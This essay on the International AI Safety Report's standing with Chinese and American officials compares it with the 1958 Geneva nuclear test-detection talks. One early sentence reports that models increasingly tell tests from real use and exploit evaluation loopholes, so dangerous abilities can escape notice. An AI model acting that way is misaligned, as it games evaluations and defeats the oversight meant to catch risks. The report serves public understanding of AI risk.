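# The Standing of the International AI Safety Report with Chinese and American Officials

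## What the International AI Safety Report is and how officials can use it

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a survey of published research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots and software agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. Two full editions have come out, in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 governments name experts to comment on the drafts.

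China had an expert on both editions. The United States had one on the first but is not on the second edition's list of countries that named an expert. Companies in these two countries build most of the world's strongest AI systems, so the Report's standing with their officials matters more than its standing with most other governments. If both governments accepted its findings, they could start negotiations from the same technical facts, even if they agreed on little else. The Cold War test-ban talks started this way, from the conclusions of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests.

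### Contents and editions

Both editions cover the three questions set out in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025): what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. They draw their answers from other people's research. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (systems that are unreliable or escape human control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs). An official reading it would learn, for example, that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

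The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policy. It notes, for example, that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such measures are voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law, but it leaves open whether other governments should follow. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. It does not say which mistake is worse. A government can therefore easily associate itself with the Report without conceding anything on policy, but an official who wants support for a particular proposal has to build the argument alone.

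In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, speaking as a researcher and not as the Report's chair, argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. He drew a comparison with the management of nuclear risks.

| Text | Published | Summit or subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 2025 edition | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
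| First key update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 edition | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India |

The two short key updates exist because a yearly report goes out of date between editions. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI shared early results for its model o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report* asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The Chair's office announced the 2026 edition in its press release on the second key update, which AAP carried as *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report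 released*. No further update or third edition appears to have followed by early December 2026.

The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor, which also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The remaining subjects, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, are closer to what two rival powers might negotiate about.

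### Who writes and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the work. The Chair has ultimate responsibility, decides the scope and final wording, and appoints the writing group, the independent researchers who draft the text. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but does not write them. A secretariat helps recruit the writers, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Its staff work at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

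Outside specialists saw early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The rules require the panel to meet at least twice for each report, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring its members to agreement. If they fail, the Chair decides, so a panel nominee cannot force the removal of a sentence. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

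British officials wrote these rules for the first report and meant to review them before any later one. The arrangement seems to have stayed in place for the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, its panel gave "technical feedback only" and the writers had full discretion over the content.

On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government goes further and denies that any government or company influenced the content. This is believable as far as control of the text goes, given who has the final say. But the secretariat also advises the Chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suit policymakers, and nine of its 14 named staff in 2026 worked at the British institute. The Crown owns the copyright. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term international home for it.

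The Report was partly inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, according to both Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the UK government when it announced the rules. Delegates from the IPCC's member governments agree the wording of each summary for policymakers line by line before publication. This is slow and lets a government weaken a sentence it dislikes, but afterwards no government can easily disown the result. No government approves the Report, so its writers keep their independence but go without the political buy-in that approval can encourage. A disclaimer at the front warns that the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. To encourage buy-in for the UN's AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for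 UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended letting a political council amend the language of the annual report by a two-thirds vote, which is closer to the IPCC's practice.

### Five steps of official standing

Since no government signs off on the findings, a government's attitude to the Report has to be read from smaller acts. There are five worth separating, and each asks more of a government than the one before:

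1. The government names an expert to the Expert Advisory Panel.
2. That expert comments on drafts.
3. The country appears in the published text among those that named an expert.
4. Officials cite the Report in government documents or speeches.
5. Negotiators rely on it in talks with another government.

Naming an expert commits a government to very little. Some governments chose serving officials for the 2025 edition and others chose outsiders. Kenya's nominee came from a ministry and Japan's from Sony. A Sony executive can't commit Japan to anything, and under the disclaimer a ministry official on the panel doesn't commit Kenya either.

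Naming someone to the panel also does not guarantee a country a place on the published list. In July 2025, the list of panel members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The 2026 edition, published seven months later, listed 29 nominating countries, but not the United States. Australia and the Philippines, whose nominations Britain was still awaiting in July, are both on the 2026 list.

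Commenting on drafts is the hardest early step to observe. The contributor lists show who sat on the panel but don't show who sent detailed comments, so a country's presence on them is weak evidence that anyone in its government has read the text closely.

Britain expects panel members to share and promote the findings at home, but it cannot make a ministry cite them. Some governments do publicize the Report. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) puts the Report's second key update on an official website and names the country's representative on the panel. India's technology minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition and described it as helpful in shaping national strategies. These are shows of support from governments already represented on the panel, and they fall short of official use, which means that a government's own document, speech or negotiator relies on the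 Report. A clear example would be an Australian regulator using one of its findings to justify a rule.

The biggest difference is between citing the Report and relying on it in a negotiation. An official writing a speech can pick the findings that suit it, but a negotiator who accepts the Report as a factual starting point must also accept findings that help the other side, for instance that a safeguard their own government has been praising does not work well. A minister's praise for the Report is therefore weak evidence that the government would accept such a finding under pressure.

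A government could also skip steps. Its officials may read and quote the Report even if it keeps its name off the list, so a refusal to be listed is good evidence of how the government wants to look but weaker evidence of what its staff use. Most official documents and speeches can be searched publicly, so if nobody can find a citation in them, there probably aren't many. Negotiators' briefing papers usually stay secret, so finding no sign that negotiators rely on the Report proves less.

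Scholars also use the Report. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, cites both full editions and the October update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda for safety research, draws research proposals from the Report. Its steering committee included scientists from China and the United States, and some government representatives also took part. This is good evidence that researchers from both countries can work from the Report together, but it does not show that either government would.

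### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Research on why officials use some scientific assessments and ignore others offers a way to judge what might move a government up these steps. Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues studied cases that included El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, North Atlantic fisheries and US water management. A 2003 paper from this work drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, an article on how scientists communicate in volcanic crises. The researchers found that three qualities decide whether an assessment has influence. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* later applied much the same three qualities to the agency's expert committees.

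*From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as credible if it meets the standards of evidence that scientists generally accept, relevant (Cash and colleagues wrote "salient") if it meets the needs of decision-makers, and legitimate if the process behind it was fair and took account of the different parties' values and interests. Information needs enough of all three at the same time, so a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another.

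The report's finding that models can tell tests from real use rests on published research. An engineer in Beijing or San Francisco can look up the studies and judge whether they support it, without having to trust the British government or Bengio.

How relevant the report is depends on the decision officials face. Two governments discussing a ban on some dangerous use of AI would want to know how each could catch the other cheating, much as the scientists in Geneva had to say which nuclear tests instruments could detect. The 2026 edition has sections on safeguards, monitoring and how companies manage risk, but no section on verifying an agreement between states. Officials could find the whole report credible and still lack the information they need for those talks.

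The Report's legitimacy depends on how its process looks to officials in Beijing and Washington. An official in Beijing could accept the science and still object that an American ally commissioned the Report, supplies most of its secretariat and owns the copyright. The presence of a Chinese nominee on the panel and two Tsinghua University scientists among the senior advisers partly answers that objection, but it might also make an official in Washington trust the Report less.

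Cash and colleagues also note that improving one quality can weaken another. Line-by-line approval on the IPCC's model would probably make the Chinese and American governments more willing to endorse the findings. But it would also add months to production, and the January 2025 report already needed a correction at the front on the day it appeared.

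## The 1958 Geneva experts' study and the test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The scientists who met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 had a much narrower subject than the Report's. Western and Soviet-bloc governments had asked them whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. On 21 August they agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring posts could detect them, within limits. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Within months, new data had undermined the estimates behind the network. The three governments never agreed on new estimates, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor.

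The fullest early history is Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966). It draws on the negotiating records and on interviews with President Eisenhower and most of the American scientists who took part. It gives no references for the interviews, so readers can't check the parts based on them. The interviewees it lists are American, British or UN officials and scientists, so its account of Soviet motives is partly guesswork.

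### An offer that Washington expected Moscow to refuse

In the spring of 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to begin a large series and was losing the argument in public. It had long insisted that a control system be in place before any ban. On 8 April Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, repeating an earlier suggestion that technical experts from both sides study control measures. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, apparently drafted the letter. When someone asked what would happen if the Soviets accepted, Dulles replied that this was extremely unlikely but a risk he was willing to take.

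Khrushchev turned the idea down. Eisenhower made the offer again on 28 April, this time tying it specifically to a test ban, and on 9 May Khrushchev surprised most American officials by accepting.

The State Department had sent the second letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme. The administration therefore had no agreed plan for what to do if the experts succeeded. Its leaders had also spent little time on detection. Among the papers circulated to the National Security Council with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the first study of a test halt concerned what the United States would lose by stopping. When the physicist Hans Bethe briefed the council in April, members spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on detection, although his panel's report gave the two subjects equal space.

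### The delegations and their instructions

The West sent a single panel of seven scientists. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it, and the other two Americans were Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. John Cockcroft and William Penney came from Britain, Yves Rocard from France and Ormond Solandt from Canada. Washington had tried to balance the American members' opinions on a test ban. The AEC's chairman proposed Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who strongly opposed a ban, but met so much resistance that he put forward Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference.

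Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which included the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov, the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky and Semen Tsarapkin, one of Moscow's leading diplomats. Tsarapkin did not speak in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was shaping the Soviet position. The Western panel had no diplomat among its members, though three State Department officials came as advisers. The one in charge of disarmament was 33 and fairly junior. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania also sent delegations. Scoville, who advised the Western panel, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that they only read out papers the Soviets seemed to have written.

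Dulles said on 10 June that he had told the American experts to treat the work as purely technical. He suggested they might have to report that a system was imperfect but had, say, a 75 percent chance of catching a violation. He did not expect them to need political guidance.

Various scientists had urged the administration to decide beforehand how small an explosion the network had to detect. It didn't, so the American delegation had to choose a figure in Geneva. Any network misses explosions below some size, and deciding how much undetected testing is tolerable means weighing the military value of small weapons against the value of a ban. Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing, and one of its few political instructions to the experts was not to mention China. But the network had to cover the Chinese mainland, partly because the Soviet Union might otherwise test there, so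 the experts asked for a "worldwide" system.

TIME's *Down to Business* reported that the Soviets threatened to boycott the meeting just before it opened. They came, but spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded. The Western panel insisted on a technical agenda. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, presumably to get instructions, and then agreed.

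### Detecting an explosion and identifying it

The experts looked at four ways to notice a nuclear explosion from far away.

Instruments on the ground could detect the pressure wave from a one-kiloton explosion (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) set off at altitudes up to 30 kilometres, and perhaps 50. Underwater microphones could detect even small explosions in the ocean from 10,000 kilometres away. Meteors and volcanoes sometimes make similar waves, so the acoustic method needed support from other methods.

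Explosions at or above ground level also give off gamma rays, which produce a radio pulse. The pulse travels a long way, but beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from a lightning flash. A tester might also suppress it by shielding the bomb. As evidence, an American scientist cited an explosion that had produced no pulse, but then had to admit that it had taken place 75 feet underground. The Soviets found this very funny and never fully accepted that shielding worked.

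Radioactive debris is the only conclusive proof of a nuclear explosion. Ground posts could collect it as fallout 5 to 20 days after a test. Aircraft could collect fresher samples within 2 to 5 days, which would establish the time and place of the test much more accurately. The Soviets resisted the use of aircraft for weeks because they feared spying. They finally agreed that a country's own planes could fly set routes over its territory with foreign observers on board. This compromise was the only point on which the Western scientists sent the wording to Washington for approval.

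None of these methods works well for a test deep underground, where the rock traps the debris and blocks the pressure wave and radio pulse. Only a tremor reaches distant instruments, and earthquakes make tremors all the time. A seismograph may therefore *detect* an underground test, recording that something happened, without anyone being able to *identify* it as a test.

The Western scientists relied on one clue to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station first records a push away from the source (a compression). In an earthquake the ground usually moves outward in some directions and inward in others, so some stations first record a pull (a rarefaction). A clear pull at any station means the event was an earthquake. If every station records a push, or if the first movement is too faint to read,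 the event could still be an explosion.

The first motion of a seismic signal is easily lost in the earth's background noise. If an analyst misses the initial push from an explosion, the needle's next swing, in the opposite direction, looks like a pull, and the analyst mistakes the explosion for an earthquake. The experts therefore wanted strong signals from at least five stations and assumed that a first motion twice as large as the noise would be readable.

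This method can show that a tremor was an earthquake but can't prove that it was a nuclear test, so a government could always claim that a suspicious tremor was natural. To prove a test, an inspection team would have to look for signs such as fresh mine shafts and might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

Nearly all the evidence on underground tests came from one explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device that the United States had set off inside a Nevada mountain in September 1957, mainly to see whether it could test without fallout. Seismic stations within about 650 miles recorded it, as did two farther away. The most distant was in Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, where people probably would not have noticed the signal without advance warning. Investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had gone off still needed more than two months to find any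 radioactive material. The Soviets added theory and data from TNT explosions, and the two sides agreed on conclusions that were more optimistic than the original American ones but still consistent with Rainier.

Neither government revealed how well its own detection system worked. Late in the conference Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, although the AEC had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed, so the Western scientists could only conclude that the Soviet figure came from a source other than detection, conceivably ships listening to American communications.

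### One network out of three

Fedorov proposed a network of 100 to 110 posts. The Western scientists estimated that it would detect and identify 5 percent of underground explosions at one kiloton, 50 percent at five kilotons and 90 percent at 20. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90 percent at one kiloton, using first motion at five stations, would take about 650 posts. Fedorov made it obvious that the Soviet Union would not accept that many.

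On 5 August Penney presented a third design, which was intended to perform well at five kilotons and needed about 170 land posts. Fisk suggested that the experts report all three networks, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Fedorov would consider only a report that recommended a single network. Over the next six days Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington regarded Penney's network as an acceptable risk, but got no answer. The two sides still agreed on 11 August on a network much like Penney's.

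The agreed network had these main features:

- 160 to 170 posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about 10 ships.
- About 30 specialists at each post, plus support staff.
- Posts about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and about 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter continental areas.
- A good chance of detecting and identifying explosions down to one kiloton, except underground.
- Underground, the ability to clear about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those as strong as one kiloton.

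Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year worldwide would still be indistinguishable from an underground test of five kilotons or more. The experts wrote that the international control body "can" send inspectors in these cases, but they did not settle who would decide to send them or how many inspections a country would have to accept. They also recommended no equipment for detecting tests at very high altitudes, where neither side offered any experience.

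Scoville counted three major Soviet concessions: the aircraft flights, the principle of inspection, and the number of posts, 15 to 20 of which would be on Soviet soil. He concluded that the Soviets did not plan to cheat, because they had pushed for a network that could detect tests as small as one kiloton, and a country planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. This is reasonable evidence, though by Western estimates the network Fedorov first proposed would have missed most small underground tests.

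### From the report to the talks

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower welcomed the finding that it was technically possible to supervise a ban, especially because Soviet experts shared it (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He proposed opening talks on 31 October, based on the experts' report. The United States would stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer.

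For a short time the two blocs had common technical ground. On 28 August Soviet and American diplomats sent the Secretary-General nearly identical letters, printed in the United Nations' *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958), asking him to circulate the same text to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Two days later the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* reported on a network of 170 to 180 posts. The experts had written that a workable system was feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations", but most of the public probably took away only that it was feasible.

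Within the American government, the State Department wanted to take the lead on a ban, but the Defense Department and the AEC thought that a ban on its own would endanger American security. A State Department paper from that summer describes a message in which Teller and Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, proposed a yearly limit on fallout so that public opinion would not force the country to stop testing completely. Eisenhower's offer was a compromise under which the United States would extend its halt year by year, provided that the inspection system worked and other disarmament talks made progress.

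### The new earthquake count

The United States used the weeks before 31 October to finish testing. Its Nevada series, code-named Hardtack II, included two underground shots, Logan (5 kilotons, 16 October) and Blanca (19 kilotons, 30 October), that gave useful seismic data. American seismologists now had data from three shots instead of one, and the new data did not fit the old estimates.

They found two problems. The first was that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. They had averaged the readings from seven nearby stations to get a seismic magnitude of 4.25, leaving out three stations at similar distances that had recorded nothing. Logan and Blanca showed that the original seven gave unusually high readings. The corrected magnitude was 4.06. An explosion of a given size therefore resembled a weaker earthquake than the experts had assumed, and weak earthquakes are much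 more common than strong ones.

The second problem was that first motions were fainter than expected. The Americans decided that a first motion had to be three times as large as the noise to be readable, while the experts had assumed twice as large. So there were more earthquakes to sort through, and the network could identify a smaller share of them as earthquakes.

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to work out whether anything could restore the network's performance. The panel's findings, which went to Eisenhower in March 1959, included these estimates:

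| Earthquakes a year, worldwide, that the network could not tell from a test | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
| Same network, Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved network, Hardtack II data | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The improvements included 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, and the use of other clues besides first motion.

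The new data raised the estimated number of unidentified events of five kilotons or more from between 20 and 100 a year to about 1,500. This multiplied the inspections required by a draft that the Western delegations had put forward on 16 December 1958, before they had absorbed the data. The draft required an inspection of every such event, which meant about two a week worldwide on the experts' highest estimate and about four a day on the new one. Jacobson and Stein calculate that at least 100 to 600 inspections a year would have been in the Soviet Union and mainland China.

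When the Americans presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959, Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, accused them of trying to wreck the talks or to open the way for spying. He insisted that the experts' report was the agreed basis and that nobody should reopen it. Later that month the Soviet Union proposed that any inspection require the consent of all three nuclear powers, which would have given it a veto. A telegram listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* shows that in May the Soviet Union was still refusing technical talks on seismic detection.

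The Soviets also had a reasonable scientific objection. Two of their scientists wrote in *Pravda* that the change in Rainier's magnitude was within the margin of error. They were right, because the correction was 0.19 and seismologists said such magnitudes were accurate to within 0.4. All three American shots had also been fired in the same place and the same kind of rock. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist in the later talks, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. This uncertainty was larger than the change due to Hardtack II, and Panofsky thought Americans had probably overemphasised the new count. The figure of 1,500 probably deserved little more confidence than the 20 to 100 it replaced. The finding about faint first motions seems more reliable, and the American scientists later relied on it more.

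### The big hole

Teller had asked scientists at his laboratory in Livermore and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, to look for ways to evade the network. They came up with several fanciful schemes. Then Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, revived the idea of setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. The Conference of Experts had dismissed this idea after Bethe presented a paper against it.

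An ordinary underground explosion crushes the rock around it and sends a strong tremor through the ground. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, and the tremor is far weaker. Specialists call this decoupling. The explosion's apparent size, as a distant seismograph would record it, is

apparent yield = actual yield ÷ decoupling factor

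Latter estimated a factor of 300. A 10-kiloton bomb would then look like an explosion of about 33 tons, far below anything the network could identify, and a 1.5-megaton test would in principle look like an ordinary five-kiloton shot.

For the 10-kiloton bomb, Latter's theory called for a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. The tester would first have to remove about 24 million cubic feet of rock or salt without anyone noticing, and many scientists doubted that this was feasible. British experiments with small TNT charges tended to support the theory, but as of September 1965 the United States had not yet tested it with a nuclear device.

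Although Bethe favoured a ban, he accepted Latter's argument and even suggested that muffling might reduce a signal by a factor of 700. The Berkner panel heard this but wrote only that muffling could reduce a signal "by a factor of ten or more". At a factor of 10, a 10-kiloton bomb still looks like a one-kiloton explosion. Jacobson and Stein call the understatement grossly misleading. Officials had kept the theory secret partly because they feared teaching the Soviets how to cheat, and they did not publish Latter's paper until 22 December 1959. For most of that year Americans argued in public about earthquake counts, although many insiders were more worried about tests muffled in cavities.

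### The working group of late 1959

In 1959 a first technical working group agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests at high altitudes, where the two sides had few differences. In November the Soviet Union agreed to a second group, to deal with underground tests, on condition that the scientists discuss rules for choosing which events to inspect. This group met 21 times between 25 November and 18 December, with Fisk and Fedorov again leading the main delegations.

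The Soviet scientists evidently could not sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958, or that implied more inspections. The Americans had no such detailed orders, but they knew how much their government cared about control and had decided to be conservative. Bethe and Latter presented the cavity theory in the second week. Bethe later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Soviets might cheat on a huge scale. After some resistance, the Soviets conceded that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

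The Soviets also disputed what the Hardtack II data meant. They wanted to exclude extreme readings from the averages used to calculate magnitudes, and by their calculation the data implied fewer earthquakes that resembled a test of a given size, not more. They argued that the recordings of faint first motions proved nothing about the agreed network because the American seismographs did not match those the experts had recommended in 1958. The Russian and English texts of the 1958 report turned out to differ on this point, so each side believed the experts had recommended its own kind of instrument. The only American scientist at the conference who was fluent in Russian had gone home before the final drafting. The Americans quickly built a seismograph that followed the Soviet interpretation and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours,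 and the instrument built to the Soviet interpretation was clearly worse at showing first motion, but the Soviets did not change their position.

The scientists also failed to agree on rules for inspection. According to the Americans, the Soviet rules would have classed both Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov complained, correctly, that the American rules would leave most tremors under suspicion. The scientists agreed only on possible improvements to instruments and techniques, and each of the three delegations attached its own view of everything else. Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity in front of the diplomats, and Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided Soviet experts".

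### The treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States tried to get around the dispute by proposing to ban only those underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, roughly a 19-kiloton explosion in the soft volcanic rock of the Nevada site, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets still wanted a ban on all tests. The two sides moved closer on some points, but not on compulsory inspection. In August 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned the informal halt to testing and carried out about 50 tests in three months. Scoville had predicted in his account of the conference that the Soviet Union would openly break an agreement rather than risk being caught in a secret test. The Geneva talks ended in January 1962, and a new committee of 18 nations took up the subject that March.

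By then, detection looked somewhat easier overall than most American scientists had thought even in 1958. New research cut the estimated number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union each year from about 100 to 40 above magnitude 4.75, and from about 600 to 170 above magnitude 4.0. Seismographs in deep holes proved five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface, and stations in the United States picked up a French test in the Sahara. But a bomb in loose sediment gave a signal about seven times weaker than the same bomb in Nevada's volcanic rock.

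This did not save the full ban. The United States still wanted the right to inspect suspicious events on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had come to argue that each country's own instruments were enough. American negotiators went to Moscow in July 1963 with instructions to seek a full ban first, but they came back with a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and left underground testing legal. Each side could police the treaty with its own equipment, so it needed no international posts or inspectors. Senator Albert Gore had proposed a partial ban as early as November 1958. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

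### Did the experts help or mislead?

Critics such as the physicist Freeman Dyson blamed the experts for promising more than seismology could deliver. Jacobson and Stein think later experiments answered this criticism, and the technical work was about as good as the evidence allowed. They are probably right about the forecast, given the results of 1962. But the experts put a precise range on an estimate that rested almost entirely on one explosion. That error would hardly matter in a journal article, but it was very hard to correct once two governments had agreed to it.

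Robert Gilpin, in an earlier study of American scientists and nuclear policy, argued that the delegation's members made avoidable mistakes because they lacked political guidance. Jacobson and Stein put more of the blame on the people who sent them. Fisk asked Washington whether the threshold was acceptable, but Washington did not tell him. It is hard to see what else he should have done, short of refusing to sign.

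The most serious criticism is that the experts recommended a single network. More posts can make up for fewer inspections, and a government that distrusts the staff can ask for more posts. Once the experts had named one combination and the Soviets treated it as fixed, the negotiators could no longer make such trades easily. If Fedorov had accepted Fisk's suggestion to present three networks and the limits of each, the Hardtack II data might have led the governments to switch from one option to another instead of destroying the basis they had agreed on. The Americans seem to have learned this lesson, since they insisted on recommending alternatives in the first working group of 1959.

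Jacobson and Stein, however, doubt that the United States would have entered the talks without the experts' report, because its agencies were too divided to agree on a position. This seems to be the best argument that the study helped. It started negotiations that ended five years later in the first major arms control treaty of the Cold War, although that treaty did not use the experts' network. Better seismology alone would probably not have produced a full ban, since the Soviet Union was demanding a veto over inspections within weeks of seeing the new data.

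Governments tried a slower method in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to study how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events. Its members came from both blocs and from neutral states, and they left diplomats to decide how much detection was enough. They worked for about two decades and ran large trials in which stations around the world exchanged real data. Their results contributed to the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and does cover underground tests.

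## Who was chosen to advise and write, November 2023 to January 2025

In Geneva in 1958, each side picked its own scientists, who wrote the findings. For the Report, governments choose advisers and the Chair chooses the writers, so China and the United States could each name someone to advise on the text but could not choose who wrote it.

### From Bletchley to a panel of 32

In late October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed a global expert panel to report on the state of AI science. A week later, at the close of the Bletchley summit, he announced that every country there had committed to nominate experts (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). In the same speech he defended inviting China, which, like the United States, had just signed the summit's declaration. Some people had told him not to invite it, and others had said he would never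 reach an agreement with it.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, contains the short mandate. The countries at the summit agreed to support an independent review of research on the most advanced AI, to come out before the next summit. The organisers also wanted the review to inform the UN's advisory body on AI. A summary of one of the summit's roundtables, which the UK government also published, adds that countries should nominate people to the Expert Advisory Panel.

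The statement lists 29 countries and the EU. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank that calls the Report "UK-led", gives the number as 28, perhaps because it leaves out Britain. British pages have since put the number of countries that agreed at Bletchley at 30. The thirtieth is probably New Zealand, which the statement doesn't list but which nominated a panel member.

On 1 February 2024 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Bengio announced a panel of 32, with one nominee each from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. (The OECD joined for the 2025 edition.) In the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". He overstated their role, since the rules published the same day let their nominees comment on drafts but not write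 them.

### What a panel member can do

Each government decides alone whom to nominate, and the UK government's rules set no qualifications for nominees. The Chair must choose writers from a range of backgrounds and specialisms, but no country has a reserved place among them. The rules also call for a review of the panel's membership after every AI summit, which gives governments regular chances to change their nominee or drop out quietly.

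A panel member influences the report mainly through persuasion. Suppose China's nominee thought a passage on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was unfair to the Chinese companies that release many of them. He could press for different wording at a panel meeting. If Bengio kept the passage anyway, the nominee could ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix, so readers would at least know he had objected.

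It is hard to tell how often members have done this. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page near the end headed "Differing views". The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions have no such heading. Members may have agreed more often by then, settled for footnotes, or preferred not to disagree in public. The lack of a recorded objection is therefore weak evidence that a nominee accepted the text, and even weaker evidence that his government did.

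Members' duty to promote the findings at home comes from a British notice listing the people who advise Bengio, not from the 2024 rules. The notice contains no deadline and no request to report back. In February 2025 the UK government made the job easier by adding translations of the executive summary, including one in Chinese.

### Yi Zeng

China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body (Landi, 2024, *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*). Zeng works on AI modelled on the brain and on the ethics and safety of AI. He has stayed on the panel throughout, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists him as a co-author.

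He holds no government office that would let him make policy, but he advises several bodies that do or that report to them. According to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of his posts on the website of his research project, these include:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology's committee on the governance of new-generation AI, since 2019;
- the AI committee of the national commission on the ethics of science and technology, since 2020;
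- China's national commission for UNESCO, as a consultant, since 2020.

Zeng is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. He was a member of the UN advisory body on AI that the Report was supposed to inform, so he could follow the work from both the Report's side and the UN's.

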